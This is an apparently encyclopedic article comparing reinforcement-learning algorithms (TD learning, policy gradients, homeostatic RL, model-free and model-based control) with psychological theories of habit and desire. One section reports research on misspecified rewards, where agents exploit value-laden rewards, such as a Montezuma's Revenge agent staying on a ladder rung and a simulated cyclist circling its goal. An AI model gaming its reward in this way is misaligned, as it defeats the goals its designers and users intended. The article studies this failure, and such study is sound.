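# Reinforcement learning and the formation of human habits and desires

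## Reward, habit and desire: what is being compared

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error from a signal of how well things went. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it as a theory of how animals and people learn. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots. The two uses share a vocabulary and part of a history, so writers on either side often explain one by the other, describing a person's craving as a kind of training or a trained program as something with wants. How good these explanations are depends on which fact about people the writer has in mind, and people often don't distinguish between several of these facts in everyday speech.

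A woman gets a phone message from a friend she has missed. The next day she checks her phone to see whether he has written again. He has, so she starts checking more often. She has now learned an action. Some months later she reaches for her phone in every lift and queue, before she has thought of anyone. She does this even on holiday, when only her office is writing and she has resolved to ignore it. By then she has also begun to care about messages themselves. An evening without any leaves her feeling flat, and when her phone breaks she borrows a laptop to check for them.

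In the first weeks her checking was a goal-directed action, which she chose based on the result she expected and how much she wanted it at the time. By the holiday it had become a habit, an action that a situation triggers regardless of how much the person currently wants its result. The borrowed laptop is evidence of a desire, a state of wanting something. (Philosophers dispute whether desire consists in motivation, pleasure or reward learning.) A habit is tied to a particular movement in a particular kind of situation, so reaching into her pocket accomplishes nothing without the phone. A desire can lead to any action that might serve it, including actions the person has never tried.

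### The parts of a reinforcement learner

Computer scientists describe the learner as an agent and everything it interacts with as its environment, which can include parts of the agent's own body. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning its situation as far as the agent can detect it. It takes an action and receives a reward, a single number for how good the latest outcome was. The agent learns from this number without being told what the right action would have been, unlike a program in supervised learning, which studies examples with the correct answers attached. The rule the agent uses to pick actions, whether learned or supplied by a programmer, is its policy.

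Value is the total future reward that the agent expects from a state or an action, and it can differ sharply from the reward on the spot. Suppose a program has to leave a maze in which the exit pays 10 and every other step costs 1. Stepping onto a square three moves from the exit costs 1, as it does anywhere else. But for an agent that heads straight out, the value of standing there is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. For an agent that wanders at random the same square is worth less, because value depends on the policy the agent will go on to follow. Most versions of the theory also count later rewards for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

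V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the state and r₁, r₂, r₃ are the rewards that follow it. With γ at 0.9, the square is worth −1 − 0.9 + 8.1, or 6.2. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is almost certainly not a reward in itself but has value as a step towards the coffee. Agents have to estimate values from experience, and many use the reward prediction error, which is the reward they receive plus the reward they now expect, minus the reward they had expected.

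Psychologists had drawn a related distinction long before. A primary reinforcer, such as food, strengthens behaviour innately, while a secondary reinforcer, such as money, does so only because experience has paired it with other reinforcers. Once the program has learned the value of the square near the exit, that square works much like money. Reaching it can strengthen the moves that led there, although the square itself gives no reward.

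The vocabulary so far applies fairly well to the woman with the phone, but reward is harder to carry over. A machine's designer sets its reward to communicate what it is to achieve, and no one does this for the woman. Haas discusses what the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward, which is that an organism receives only sensations from the world, such as the taste of an apple, and must somehow work out for itself how good they are. One proposal is that evolution has built mechanisms that turn certain sensations into pleasure or displeasure. Another, compatible with the first, is that people also set themselves goals, such as marrying or going to graduate school, and that their brains compute reward from the distance still to go. If the second proposal is even partly right, some of a person's rewards depend on what she already wants, and a theory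 that derives wants from rewards still has to explain where those goals came from.

Another mismatch is in how reward affects the learner. Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) include a small dictionary of human and machine terms for engineers in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*. Under "outcome", they note that a reward doesn't change a machine's internal state unless somebody has explicitly modelled the change. When an animal eats, it becomes less hungry, so the next mouthful is worth less to it. A designer can write hunger into a program, but a plain RL agent can keep collecting the same 10 points indefinitely without them losing value.

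### From the law of effect to acquired drives

The psychological half of this history begins with Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who studied how cats learn to escape from boxes. His *Animal Intelligence* (1911) stated two laws. Under the law of effect, satisfaction that accompanies or closely follows a response strengthens its connection with the situation and makes the response more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens the connection. Under the law of exercise, the connection grows stronger with use, in proportion to how often and how vigorously the animal has made the response in that situation. Reward and repetition were separate causes in Thorndike's theory, and he thought that a barely satisfying response made often might become more firmly connected than a very satisfying one made rarely.

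The delay between action and reward mattered too. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button. The cat would be quickest to learn prompt escape in the one-second box, and would almost certainly never learn it in the five-hundred-second box.

Thorndike defined a satisfying state by conduct, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. An observer can therefore identify a satisfier without first seeing what the animal learns from it. Satisfiers need not do the animal any good, and Thorndike's examples for humans included overeating and alcoholic intoxication. He also listed "society when lonesome" alongside food when hungry, so the phone message may be a secondary reinforcer, like money, or a small amount of a primary one.

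According to the law of effect, satisfaction only strengthens the bond between situation and response, and learning involves no knowledge of the result. Thorndike denied that the idea of an act's result could by itself produce the act, and he held that exercise and effect account for all learning. On this theory, a cat does not turn the button in order to get out, and every learned action is a habit in roughly the modern sense.

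Other psychologists wanted to know what makes an animal act at all. Robert Woodworth introduced the word "drive" in 1918, by analogy with the energy that makes a machine go, and Clark Hull built a theory on it in the 1940s. *Drives*, a pair of encyclopedia articles by Young and Brown from the 1960s, explains the theory's main idea, that a response gains strength when it reduces a drive such as hunger. Association with this relief can also create secondary drives. Psychologists came to use the term "acquired drive" for a motive created by experience. Fear was the example with the best experimental support. After an experimenter has paired a neutral signal with shock, the signal alone arouses fear, and the animal learns whatever action ends the fear. Some theorists extended the idea to money, proposing that people learn to be anxious without it and that being paid relieves the anxiety. Similarly,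 the woman with the phone might be uneasy without messages more than she is fond of them.

Some theorists of the time doubted that acquired drives were needed to explain behaviour. In their view, a novelist has no drive to write, but seems to have one because society has repeatedly reinforced the acts of writing and they persist. Their doubt reflects a real difficulty with the evidence, which Young and Brown illustrate with a man who works hard, wins his boss's praise and a raise, buys a car, gets a date because of the car and so frustrates a rival. Any of these outcomes could have been his goal, and the sequence of events does not show which one was.

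According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary*, a digest of a textbook chapter on motivation, hunger affects a learned action only if the animal has had a chance to learn what the food is worth when hungry. This finding counts against Hull's idea of a general drive that energises whatever an animal has learned to do. It also means that an explanation of action must include the value of the result, which Thorndike's account left out.

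The personality psychologist Gordon Allport criticized the drive theories on different grounds. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then stop depending on them, as a tree no longer draws on its seed. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living still craves the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker. A miser who learned thrift in hardship keeps hoarding after the hardship ends. A good workman cannot do a slipshod job even when careful work costs him money.

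These examples are recognisable, but they are anecdotes, and a critic can always suggest that the sea still brings the banker some reward he has not noticed. Allport's animal evidence is firmer. He cites rats that learned a task when hungry and often went on performing it when full, and rats that kept to a long path for a time after they had learned a shorter one. In present terms, these behaviours look like habits, and they do not show that a rat had come to want the long path.

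Allport recognised that an action can become habitual without becoming a motive, because William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to instincts, had raised the objection. McDougall asked why, if practice turns means into motives, the most practised skills, such as walking and dressing, do not become increasingly appealing in themselves. Allport answered that a skill is motivating while a person is still learning it. A learner driver is eager to drive, but once driving has become automatic it merely serves other purposes. Interests such as science or a craft last because nobody ever completes them. This answer makes his theory less general, and he concedes in a footnote that a liking for walks, or for talk for its own sake, does sometimes seem to sustain itself. His answer also implies that the repetition that makes an action automatic may reduce its appeal.

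Computing adopted parts of this tradition early. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in which a pain stimulus cancelled a machine's tentative choices and a pleasure stimulus made them permanent. In 1954 Marvin Minsky saw that secondary reinforcement might be useful to artificial learners, and Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program improved its evaluation of a position by using the positions that followed. Research of this kind then became rare, until Harry Klopf argued in the 1970s that machine learning researchers were neglecting the hedonic side of behaviour, the striving to get something from the environment. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton took up his ideas at the University of Massachusetts and soon developed a model of animal conditioning that learned from changes in successive predictions. The mathematics of value came mostly from optimal control, an engineering theory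 that Richard Bellman and others had developed in the 1950s. Chris Watkins fully combined these lines of work in 1989.

Designers took some of their learning rules from conditioning experiments, so when a program behaves like a conditioned animal, the resemblance is partly built in. A resemblance is stronger evidence when nobody designed it, as when researchers in the 1990s noticed that the firing of dopamine cells in the brain resembled the error term in the algorithms.

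### Three claims

Someone who says that reward shapes people and machines alike may be making any of three claims. The error-signal claim is that both learn from the same kind of signal, the difference between the reward they received and the reward they expected. The habit claim is that reward and repetition form habits in both. The desire claim, the most ambitious, is that reward turns what was once a means into something the learner wants for its own sake.

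Even the error-signal claim has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that the brain carries out something like the algorithm. Haas points out that one can drop this and still hold the weak reading, that RL is a useful framework for thinking about how minds decide. The weak reading is much easier to support, since a formula can predict choices without describing the mechanism that produces them. But it also gives us less reason to infer anything about one kind of learner from the other.

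The claim about habit depends a good deal on how psychological terms are translated into RL terms. Many researchers equate habit with model-free RL, in which the agent acts on stored values, and goal-directed action with model-based RL, in which it uses a model of the environment to predict what each action would lead to. Guidi and colleagues include both equivalences in their dictionary. These capture one important likeness, because a stored value, like a habit, can persist after the outcome has lost its worth. But they leave out how a habit develops. The woman first checked her phone for a reason and later without one, whereas a purely model-free program never acts on a prediction of particular results, even at the start.

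The claim about desire is the easiest to mistake for a weaker one. In the maze, the program heads for a square it values at 8. If the designer removes the reward at the exit and the program keeps exploring and learning, its estimate for the square will fall and it will eventually stop going there, because the square was only a means to the reward. Allport's banker, by contrast, is supposed to still long for the sea even though the living he once earned there no longer matters to him. Persistence alone does not establish this difference, since a program whose learning has been switched off will keep visiting the square indefinitely, even without the reward. That behavior gives no reason to think it desires the square for its own sake. Better evidence would be that, long after the original reward has gone, the learner finds new routes to the old means when the familiar one is blocked and gives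 up other things to get it.

One claim can therefore be true when another is false. An agent that learns from prediction errors but replans at every step, using up-to-date information about the value of each outcome, would satisfy the error-signal claim but have no habits. Under Thorndike's law of exercise, an animal could form a habit through repetition alone, without any error in predicted reward. The woman in the lift may keep her habit of checking her phone for years after she stops caring who writes, or she may get a new phone and lose the habit in a week but still want the messages as much as before.

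## How a learning algorithm gives value to what predicts reward

The claim that people and machines learn from the same kind of error usually refers to one algorithm, temporal-difference (TD) learning. Value is a total of future reward, so an agent can't observe it when it needs it. The agent could wait until the episode is over, add up the rewards and then correct its estimate, but TD learning corrects the estimate sooner. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes she is stuck in traffic and thinks she has another 25 to go. Her new estimate of 50 minutes is already good evidence that 30 was too low, so she can learn from it before she gets home.

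### Temporal-difference learning

The agent stores an estimated value V(s) for each state s. At every step it does the following:

1. It acts, receives a reward r and finds itself in a new state s′.
2. It computes the reward prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).
3. It changes the old estimate by a fraction of the error: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. V(s′) is also an estimate, so the agent uses one estimate to correct another, which computer scientists call bootstrapping. For a fixed policy, the estimates provably converge on the correct values if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

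Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable moments and food worth 1 always follows it. The learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting, so γ is 1. On the first trial the tone has a value of 0, so the food produces an error of 1, which raises the tone's value to 0.5. On the next trial the agent expects 0.5 and receives 1, so the error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75.

| Trial | Tone's value before | Error at the tone | Error at the food | Tone's value after |
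|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |
| After long training | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| Food then omitted | about 1 | about 1 | about −1 | about 0.5 |

The error at the tone arises because the agent moves from waiting to a state of higher value. Waiting keeps a value of about 0 because a moment of waiting nearly always leads only to more waiting. The two errors in each row of training add up to 1, so the error at the tone grows by as much as the error at the food shrinks. If the food doesn't arrive after full learning, the agent receives 0 where it expected 1, and the error is about −1. Dopamine cells fire in a similar pattern.

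The trained tone is the simplest model of a secondary reinforcer. The error is the sum of the reward r and the change in value γV(s′) − V(s), and the learning rule uses only this sum. A tone that raises the agent's expectations from 0 to 1 therefore has the same effect on learning as unexpected food worth 1.

The tone can therefore pass value on to something else. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who studied conditioned reflexes in dogs, reported an experiment in which his assistant taught a dog to salivate to a metronome that preceded food. The assistant then showed the dog a black square before the metronome, without giving any food, and after ten such pairings the dog salivated at the square. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) proposed TD learning as an account of this kind of learning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal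 for something that matters to it.

The same arithmetic explains why experimenters find the effect hard to sustain. If a light comes before the fully trained tone and no food follows, the first pairing raises the light's value from 0 to 0.5, but the missing food cuts the tone's value from 1 to 0.5. The second pairing leaves the light at 0.5 and lowers the tone to 0.25. After that the light's value also falls, to 0.375 and then 0.25, because the tone it predicts is losing value. Sutton and Barto's textbook shows this rise and fall in a simulation and reports the same pattern in animals.

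Passing value backwards also helps with delays so long that Thorndike thought a cat could not learn across them. Hull later estimated that the trace an action leaves in an animal fades to nothing in 30 to 40 seconds, and he proposed that secondary reinforcement, spreading back from the goal, covers longer gaps. Experiments partly supported him by showing that delay harms learning less when regular signals fill the interval. In TD terms, each signal acquires value from the one after it, so the animal gets an error signal for its action long before the food arrives.

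### Learning what to do

So far the agent has only learned to predict. To act well, it could compare the values of the available actions and pick the highest. It could also adjust its policy directly, which is called policy-gradient learning, and this changes what we can infer about the agent's relation to reward.

The policy here is a function with many adjustable numbers, which mathematicians write together as θ. In a neural network they are the strengths of the connections. For each state s the function gives a probability π(a|s,θ) of taking each action a. Let J(θ) be the total reward that the agent can expect from the start of an episode. The policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change θ so as to increase J fastest:

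∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ q(s,a) ∇π(a|s,θ)

Here μ(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, and q(s,a) is the total reward it can expect after taking action a there. ∇ is the direction of steepest increase, and ∝ means "is proportional to". According to the formula, the agent should raise the probability of actions that are followed by more reward, with most weight on the situations it meets most often. A new policy also changes which situations the agent meets, usually in ways it can't predict. The theorem is useful because the formula contains no term for that effect, so the agent can estimate everything in it from its own experience.

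The simplest algorithm based on the theorem is called REINFORCE. After an action, the agent adds up the reward G that followed and makes the change

θ ← θ + αG ∇ln π(a|s,θ)

The last factor is the direction in θ that would make the same action more likely in the same state. For example, suppose an agent's only input is the sight of a lever, and it presses the lever with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is its only adjustable number. At θ = 0, it presses half the time, and the last factor for a press is 0.5. If α is 1, a press followed by a reward of 2 raises θ to 1 and the probability of pressing to 0.73. A reward of 0 changes nothing, and a reward of −2 lowers the probability to 0.27.

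In all three cases the agent's input was the same sight of the lever. The reward only multiplied the change to the network, setting its size and sign. Reward can therefore shape a network that never receives any information about it, so learning from reward doesn't require a representation of reward. The formula doesn't settle whether trained agents pursue reward, because a designer may add the reward to the inputs, and a network may in any case learn to detect things in its surroundings that accompany reward. Answering that question requires experiments on the agents themselves.

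The preference θ also doesn't record how much reward a press has brought. If pressing always brings a reward of 2 and leaving the lever alone brings 0, a stored value for pressing settles at 2, but θ keeps growing. It would also keep growing, more slowly, if a press brought 1. Someone who examined only the finished policy could see that the agent presses, but not how much reward a press brought.

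REINFORCE learns slowly because total rewards vary a great deal from one episode to the next. It also strengthens any action that a positive reward follows, even a disappointing one. Actor-critic methods deal with both problems by splitting the agent in two. One part, the critic, learns the values of states by TD learning. The other part, the actor, holds the policy and changes it by the critic's prediction error in place of the total reward:

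θ ← θ + αδ ∇ln π(a|s,θ)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design to a 1983 program by Barto and colleagues that learned to balance a pole. The error δ estimates an action's advantage, the survey's term for how much better the action turned out than the agent's average action in that state. The critic also saves time because, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains, its estimate replaces the many further steps the agent would otherwise need to see where an action leads.

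In this design, the actor can learn from secondary reinforcement. Suppose the critic has learned that the tone is worth 1, and the agent then happens to press a button that turns the tone on. The critic's error immediately jumps to 1, which makes the actor more likely to press the button again, even though no food has arrived yet. In the version that Sutton and Barto's textbook describes, the actor has no direct access to reward and learns only from the critic's errors.

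*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) separates two roles that standard theory assigns to reward. Reward supplies the signal that updates the agent's values, and it is also the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise. Policy-gradient learning gives a reason to keep these roles apart. Reward plainly has the updating role there, since every change to the network depends on it. The agent maximises reward in the sense that training pushes the expected return, J, upwards, but this describes the training process and leaves open what, if anything, the trained network is aiming at.

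### Reward from the state of the body

The account so far takes the reward as given. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard theory leaves the designer to choose what counts as reward, which doesn't explain what is rewarding to an animal. Defining reward as whatever animals seek, and then using reward to explain why they seek it, is circular. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, try to avoid this circularity by defining reward in terms of the body's condition, which an experimenter can measure separately from the animal's choices.

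Their theory revives Hull's idea that reinforcement is the reduction of a drive. The body has a number of regulated variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a current level hᵢ and an ideal level, or set point, hᵢ*. The drive D is the distance between the actual state H and the ideal one, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

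reward = D(before) − D(after)

The exponents n and m set how steeply drive grows with distance. If both are 1, drive equals distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 4. An animal at 4 goes to 8, so its distance from the set point falls from 6 to 2 and the meal has a reward of 4. An animal at 8 goes to 12, which is just as far from the set point, so the meal has a reward of 0. An animal already at 10 goes to 14, so the meal has a reward of −4, which makes it a punishment.

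With both exponents at 1, a starving animal at 2 would get no more from the meal than the hungry one at 4. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer n greater than m and both greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the square of the distance, and the meal is worth 32 to the animal at 4 and 48 to the animal at 2. The same choice of exponents makes thirst reduce the appeal of food and the agent prefer a steady supply to a gamble with the same average.

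They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set point over time, if it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the difference between the first drive and the last. An animal that starves from 10 down to 4 and then eats its way back has rewards of −6 and +6, which sum to 0, the same as if it had stayed at 10. With γ at 0.9 and the recovery one step later, the sum is −6 + 5.4, or −0.6, so starving is worse than staying at 10. Discounting, which people often regard as a kind of impatience, therefore helps keep an animal alive.

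Hull's theory had trouble explaining actions that animals take before they have any need. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol clearly lowered their body temperature on the first day, but over eight days the drop disappeared. When the experimenters then gave the cue without the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up at the cue keeps it closer to its set point over the following hours than doing nothing.

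Another experiment is harder to explain if reward is a bodily benefit. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water that they drank, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight into the stomach. Yet water by either route made them stop pecking once they had received enough. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the benefit of food or water from its taste and feel. In their theory, water that bypasses the mouth has an estimated benefit of 0, so it reinforces nothing, although it still quenches thirst. They suggest that saccharine, which is sweet but has no calories, is appealing because the brain overestimates its benefit.

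The estimate fits the data on water well, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because anything an animal likes without benefiting from it can count as an overestimate. The theory then needs an explanation for why the animal doesn't correct the error after many tastes. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have fixed some of these links between taste and benefit. That would explain why animals like saccharin, but would hardly explain tastes that people acquire.

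Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also object that homeostatic theories defer the question of where reward comes from, because they leave it to evolution to explain the set points. They doubt that a single number can represent bodily needs with lethal limits. For example, an animal may have to gather food while keeping its risk of death below a certain level, and they argue that maximising a single expected reward can't in general express such a constrained goal.

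The theory does help explain the finding that counted against Hull, that hunger affects an animal's learned actions only after the animal has learned what food is worth when hungry. In homeostatic RL, the agent's state includes the condition of its body, so "tone while hungry" and "tone while full" are different states. An agent that relies on stored values has to learn the value of each separately. If it was trained only while hungry, it has no stored value for the tone after a meal.

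### How a means can become an end

None of the mechanisms described so far makes the agent want a means for its own sake. The tone, like the square near the exit of the maze, has value only because it predicts reward. If the food stops coming and the agent keeps learning, the tone's value halves on every trial until almost nothing is left. Allport's banker, by contrast, kept his longing for the sea.

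In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study what happens when somebody mistakes values for rewards and trains an agent on them. They are concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them choose. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which is true may come to treat vegetables as her goal.

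The model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it succeeds with only a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, the means, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1 in 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. Now suppose a designer changes the intermediate state's reward to 5 because it is a promising place to be, and leaves the other rewards unchanged. A full round now scores 105, or about 1.03 per step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state scores 5 per step, so it stays there. Under the true rewards, it gets −1 per step, the worst possible result in this model.

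The amount of confusion needed is small. Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value under the best policy and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. They prove that for any fixed minimum degree, however slight, the agent ends up with −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough.

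They also show how a common training method could produce the confusion. Engineers often fit a reward function to people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people judge each stretch by the rewards within it. But people also consider the state each stretch ends in. If they do, and the data consist of unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the fitted reward equals the person's value function plus a constant. The agent in the three-state model then settles on the means even when M is only slightly above 1. With longer stretches, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

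An actor-critic agent also uses learned values to reinforce its actions, but it avoids this problem because its error signal contains the change in value. When it stays in the intermediate state, the value it expects next cancels the value it already had, leaving only the penalty of −1. It therefore gains from reaching a promising state but not from staying there, whereas an agent that receives the value itself as a reward collects it again at every step. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues used this kind of cancellation to design bonuses for progress that speed up learning without changing which policies are best. Without this cancellation, bonuses can go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found that a simulated cyclist rewarded for getting closer to its goal learned to circle it indefinitely.

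Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. An agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but its reward function, which was fitted to human judgements, gave credit for reaching the top rung, so the agent stayed there. The game combines two features that they consider dangerous: a goal that the agent can't revisit often and a low-reward step towards it that the agent can repeat at will. They don't claim to have proved that every environment with these features leads to the same outcome, and they expect real reward functions to fit their definition only loosely.

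An agent like this would pass the behavioural test for wanting something for its own sake. It could learn another way up if someone blocked its usual one, and it gives up the key to stay where it is. But the agent did not itself turn a means into an end, because the top rung was a source of reward for it from the start. The ladder was a means for a person, and its top rung became an end for the agent. Evolution may have done something comparable across generations. In simulations, Satinder Singh and colleagues found that evolved reward functions often reward useful means directly, because this speeds up learning. Biologists offer a similar explanation for why animals want food and play, although natural selection favours these only through their effects on reproduction.

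The banker is harder to explain because he acquired his longing within one lifetime. A learner could turn its own means into an end only if some process added its learned values to whatever generates its rewards, and the standard algorithms have no such process. Juechems and Summerfield propose that brains compute reward from the distance to self-set goals. This would provide such a process if people can adopt as a goal what they first pursued as a means.

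### From a model to a brain or a trained network

A model of this kind can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour. An agent with only stored values and an error signal will come to treat a tone like food, so explaining why animals do this doesn't require a special faculty. But other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A learner that waits until the end of each trial and then moves the tone's value halfway towards the total reward would also produce 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the learning curve in the example is not evidence for TD learning in particular.

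Pavlov's dog is more informative because the total reward after the black square was always 0. A learner that relied on totals would have given the square no value, so the dog's salivation at the square is evidence against that mechanism. But the salivation is equally consistent with the dog remembering that the square leads to the metronome and the metronome to food.

The best support for the TD model comes from predictions that nobody had tested when it appeared. If a rabbit has already learned that a tone precedes a puff of air to its eye, it learns little about a light added at the same moment as the tone, because the puff no longer surprises it. The model implies that the rabbit should learn about a light that starts *before* the tone, and that this light should gradually replace the tone as the predictor of the puff. James Kehoe and colleagues found this in rabbits in 1987, and other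 models of the time had trouble explaining it. But the model's predictions about timing also depend on assumptions about how an animal represents a signal while it lasts, so an experiment tests those assumptions along with the learning rule.

There is no such doubt about an artificial agent's learning rule, because engineers wrote it, but it is still uncertain what the rule has produced. If the lever in the earlier example was always red and always on the left, REINFORCE could have built a policy that responds to either the colour or the position. Both policies would earn identical rewards throughout training, but testing the agent with a red lever on the right would show which one it had learned.

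## Two mathematical accounts of habit

To find out whether an agent presses a lever for the sake of the result, an experimenter has to change what the result is worth to the agent. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for instance by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the food with illness. Then they give the rat the lever again. If it presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit.

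The test doesn't show what the rat has learned. The rat may have a stored record of how much reward pressing has brought, or it may have only a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, strengthened by frequent pressing. Theorists have worked out both ideas mathematically.

### Habit as a stored value

The stored-value account comes mainly from *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005). In model-free control, an agent looks up a stored value for each action, built up by temporal-difference learning or a similar rule. In model-based control, it calculates the values afresh by predicting the states and rewards each action would lead to, which takes more time and memory.

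Suppose an agent can press a lever for food pellets or pull a chain for sugar water, and always takes the action with the higher value. Pressing the lever has a value of 1.0 and pulling the chain has a value of 0.4. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless while the lever is out of reach. When the lever returns, a model-based agent predicts that pressing it leads to pellets, now worth 0, and that pulling the chain leads to sugar water, still worth 0.4, so it pulls the chain at once.

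A model-free agent may have tasted the spoiled pellets too, but its stored value of 1.0 for pressing the lever doesn't record which food it came from, so the tasting doesn't change it. The agent has to press the lever to learn that pressing is now worth less. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no food delivered, each press removes a fifth of the stored value, which goes from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, 0.410 and 0.328. The value doesn't fall below 0.4 until the fifth press, when the agent turns to the chain.

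An identical agent whose pellets are still good would also give up after five presses if the experimenter withheld its food. Experimenters withhold food from both groups during the test so that the animals can't learn anything new about the food's value. The evidence for a habit is therefore that both groups press equally, however soon they stop.

### Which system takes over

Rats tend to behave like the model-based agent after moderate training and like the model-free agent after extensive training. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has both systems and, for each action, relies on whichever is more certain of the action's value. Each system keeps a probability distribution over possible values, and the variance is its uncertainty. Uncertainty here means not knowing the action's value, which is different from risk. If an agent knows that a lever delivers a reward on exactly half of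 all presses, it is certain of the lever's value even though it can't predict the result of any one press.

Early in training, the model-based system is more certain because it makes better use of each experience. Suppose the agent has to press the lever and then enter a food tray, and both stored values start at 0. The first pellet raises the stored value of entering the tray to 0.2, but the value of pressing stays at 0 because entering the tray still had a value of 0 when the agent pressed. On the second trial, the value of pressing rises to 0.04, a fifth of 0.2. A model-based agent can work out after one pellet that pressing leads to food.

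With long training the stored values catch up. Daw and colleagues also assume that each step of the model-based system's calculation adds a small error. Neither system ever becomes fully certain, because both give old observations less weight in case the world has changed. Suppose that limited knowledge leaves the model-based system with an uncertainty of 0.006, each step of calculation adds 0.004, and the stored values have an uncertainty of 0.012. Entering the tray is one step from the food, so the model-based uncertainty is 0.010 and that system still controls the action. Pressing the lever is two steps away, so the model-based uncertainty is 0.014 and the stored value controls the action instead. The agent would go on pressing for worthless pellets but be less inclined to fetch them.

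Daw and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations. They also report some evidence for it in rats, but consider it less persuasive than the rest. In another simulation, the agent had two actions that earned two different foods, so it had less experience of each. This harmed the stored values more than the model-based system's estimates, and the model-based system kept control of both actions even after long training. By this reasoning, an agent with a lever and a chain would normally switch at once, and the five extra presses are what it would do if its stored values were in control.

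The proposal explains why an efficient agent would form habits. Both systems pursue the same reward, and following habit works better once calculation has become less reliable. But this explanation depends heavily on the assumption that the model-based system makes errors when it calculates. Without those errors, its estimates would stay more certain than the habit system's, and no amount of training would produce a habit. Such errors are plausible in a long plan, but less plausible when a rat only has to press a lever and walk to a tray.

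The proposal could also be tested with hunger, which often affects a learned action only after the animal has eaten the food while hungry. Daw and colleagues suggest that the meal makes the model-based system more certain, so that it controls the action in place of the stored values. If they are right, hunger should affect the action even without the meal in animals with damage that disables the stored values.

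### Habit as repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, remove value from habit altogether. Their model is close to Thorndike's law of exercise, under which a connection grows with use. For each situation s and action a, the agent keeps a habit strength H(s,a), a number between 0 and 1. After every action it updates the strengths of all the actions available in that situation:

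H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[c(a) − H(s,a)]

Here c(a) is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for the others, and α is a learning rate. The term in square brackets is the action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly it was expected in that situation. Reward doesn't appear in the rule, which amounts to supervised learning with whatever the agent did as the correct answer. If habit strength starts at 0 and the agent presses the lever every time, with α at 0.2, the strength rises to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488 over the first three presses and eventually approaches 1. It would rise in the same way if the lever delivered nothing.

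A learner of this kind can't discover which actions are worth taking. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports such a signal in the brains of mice and finds that it can't support learning from reward by itself. A separate, goal-directed system has to find out which actions are rewarded. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* (Miller, Ludvig and colleagues) describes how control of behaviour then passes from the goal-directed system to the habit system. The habit system learns from every action, including those the goal-directed system selected, so an action that the agent keeps taking for good reasons becomes a habit that can continue when those reasons no longer apply.

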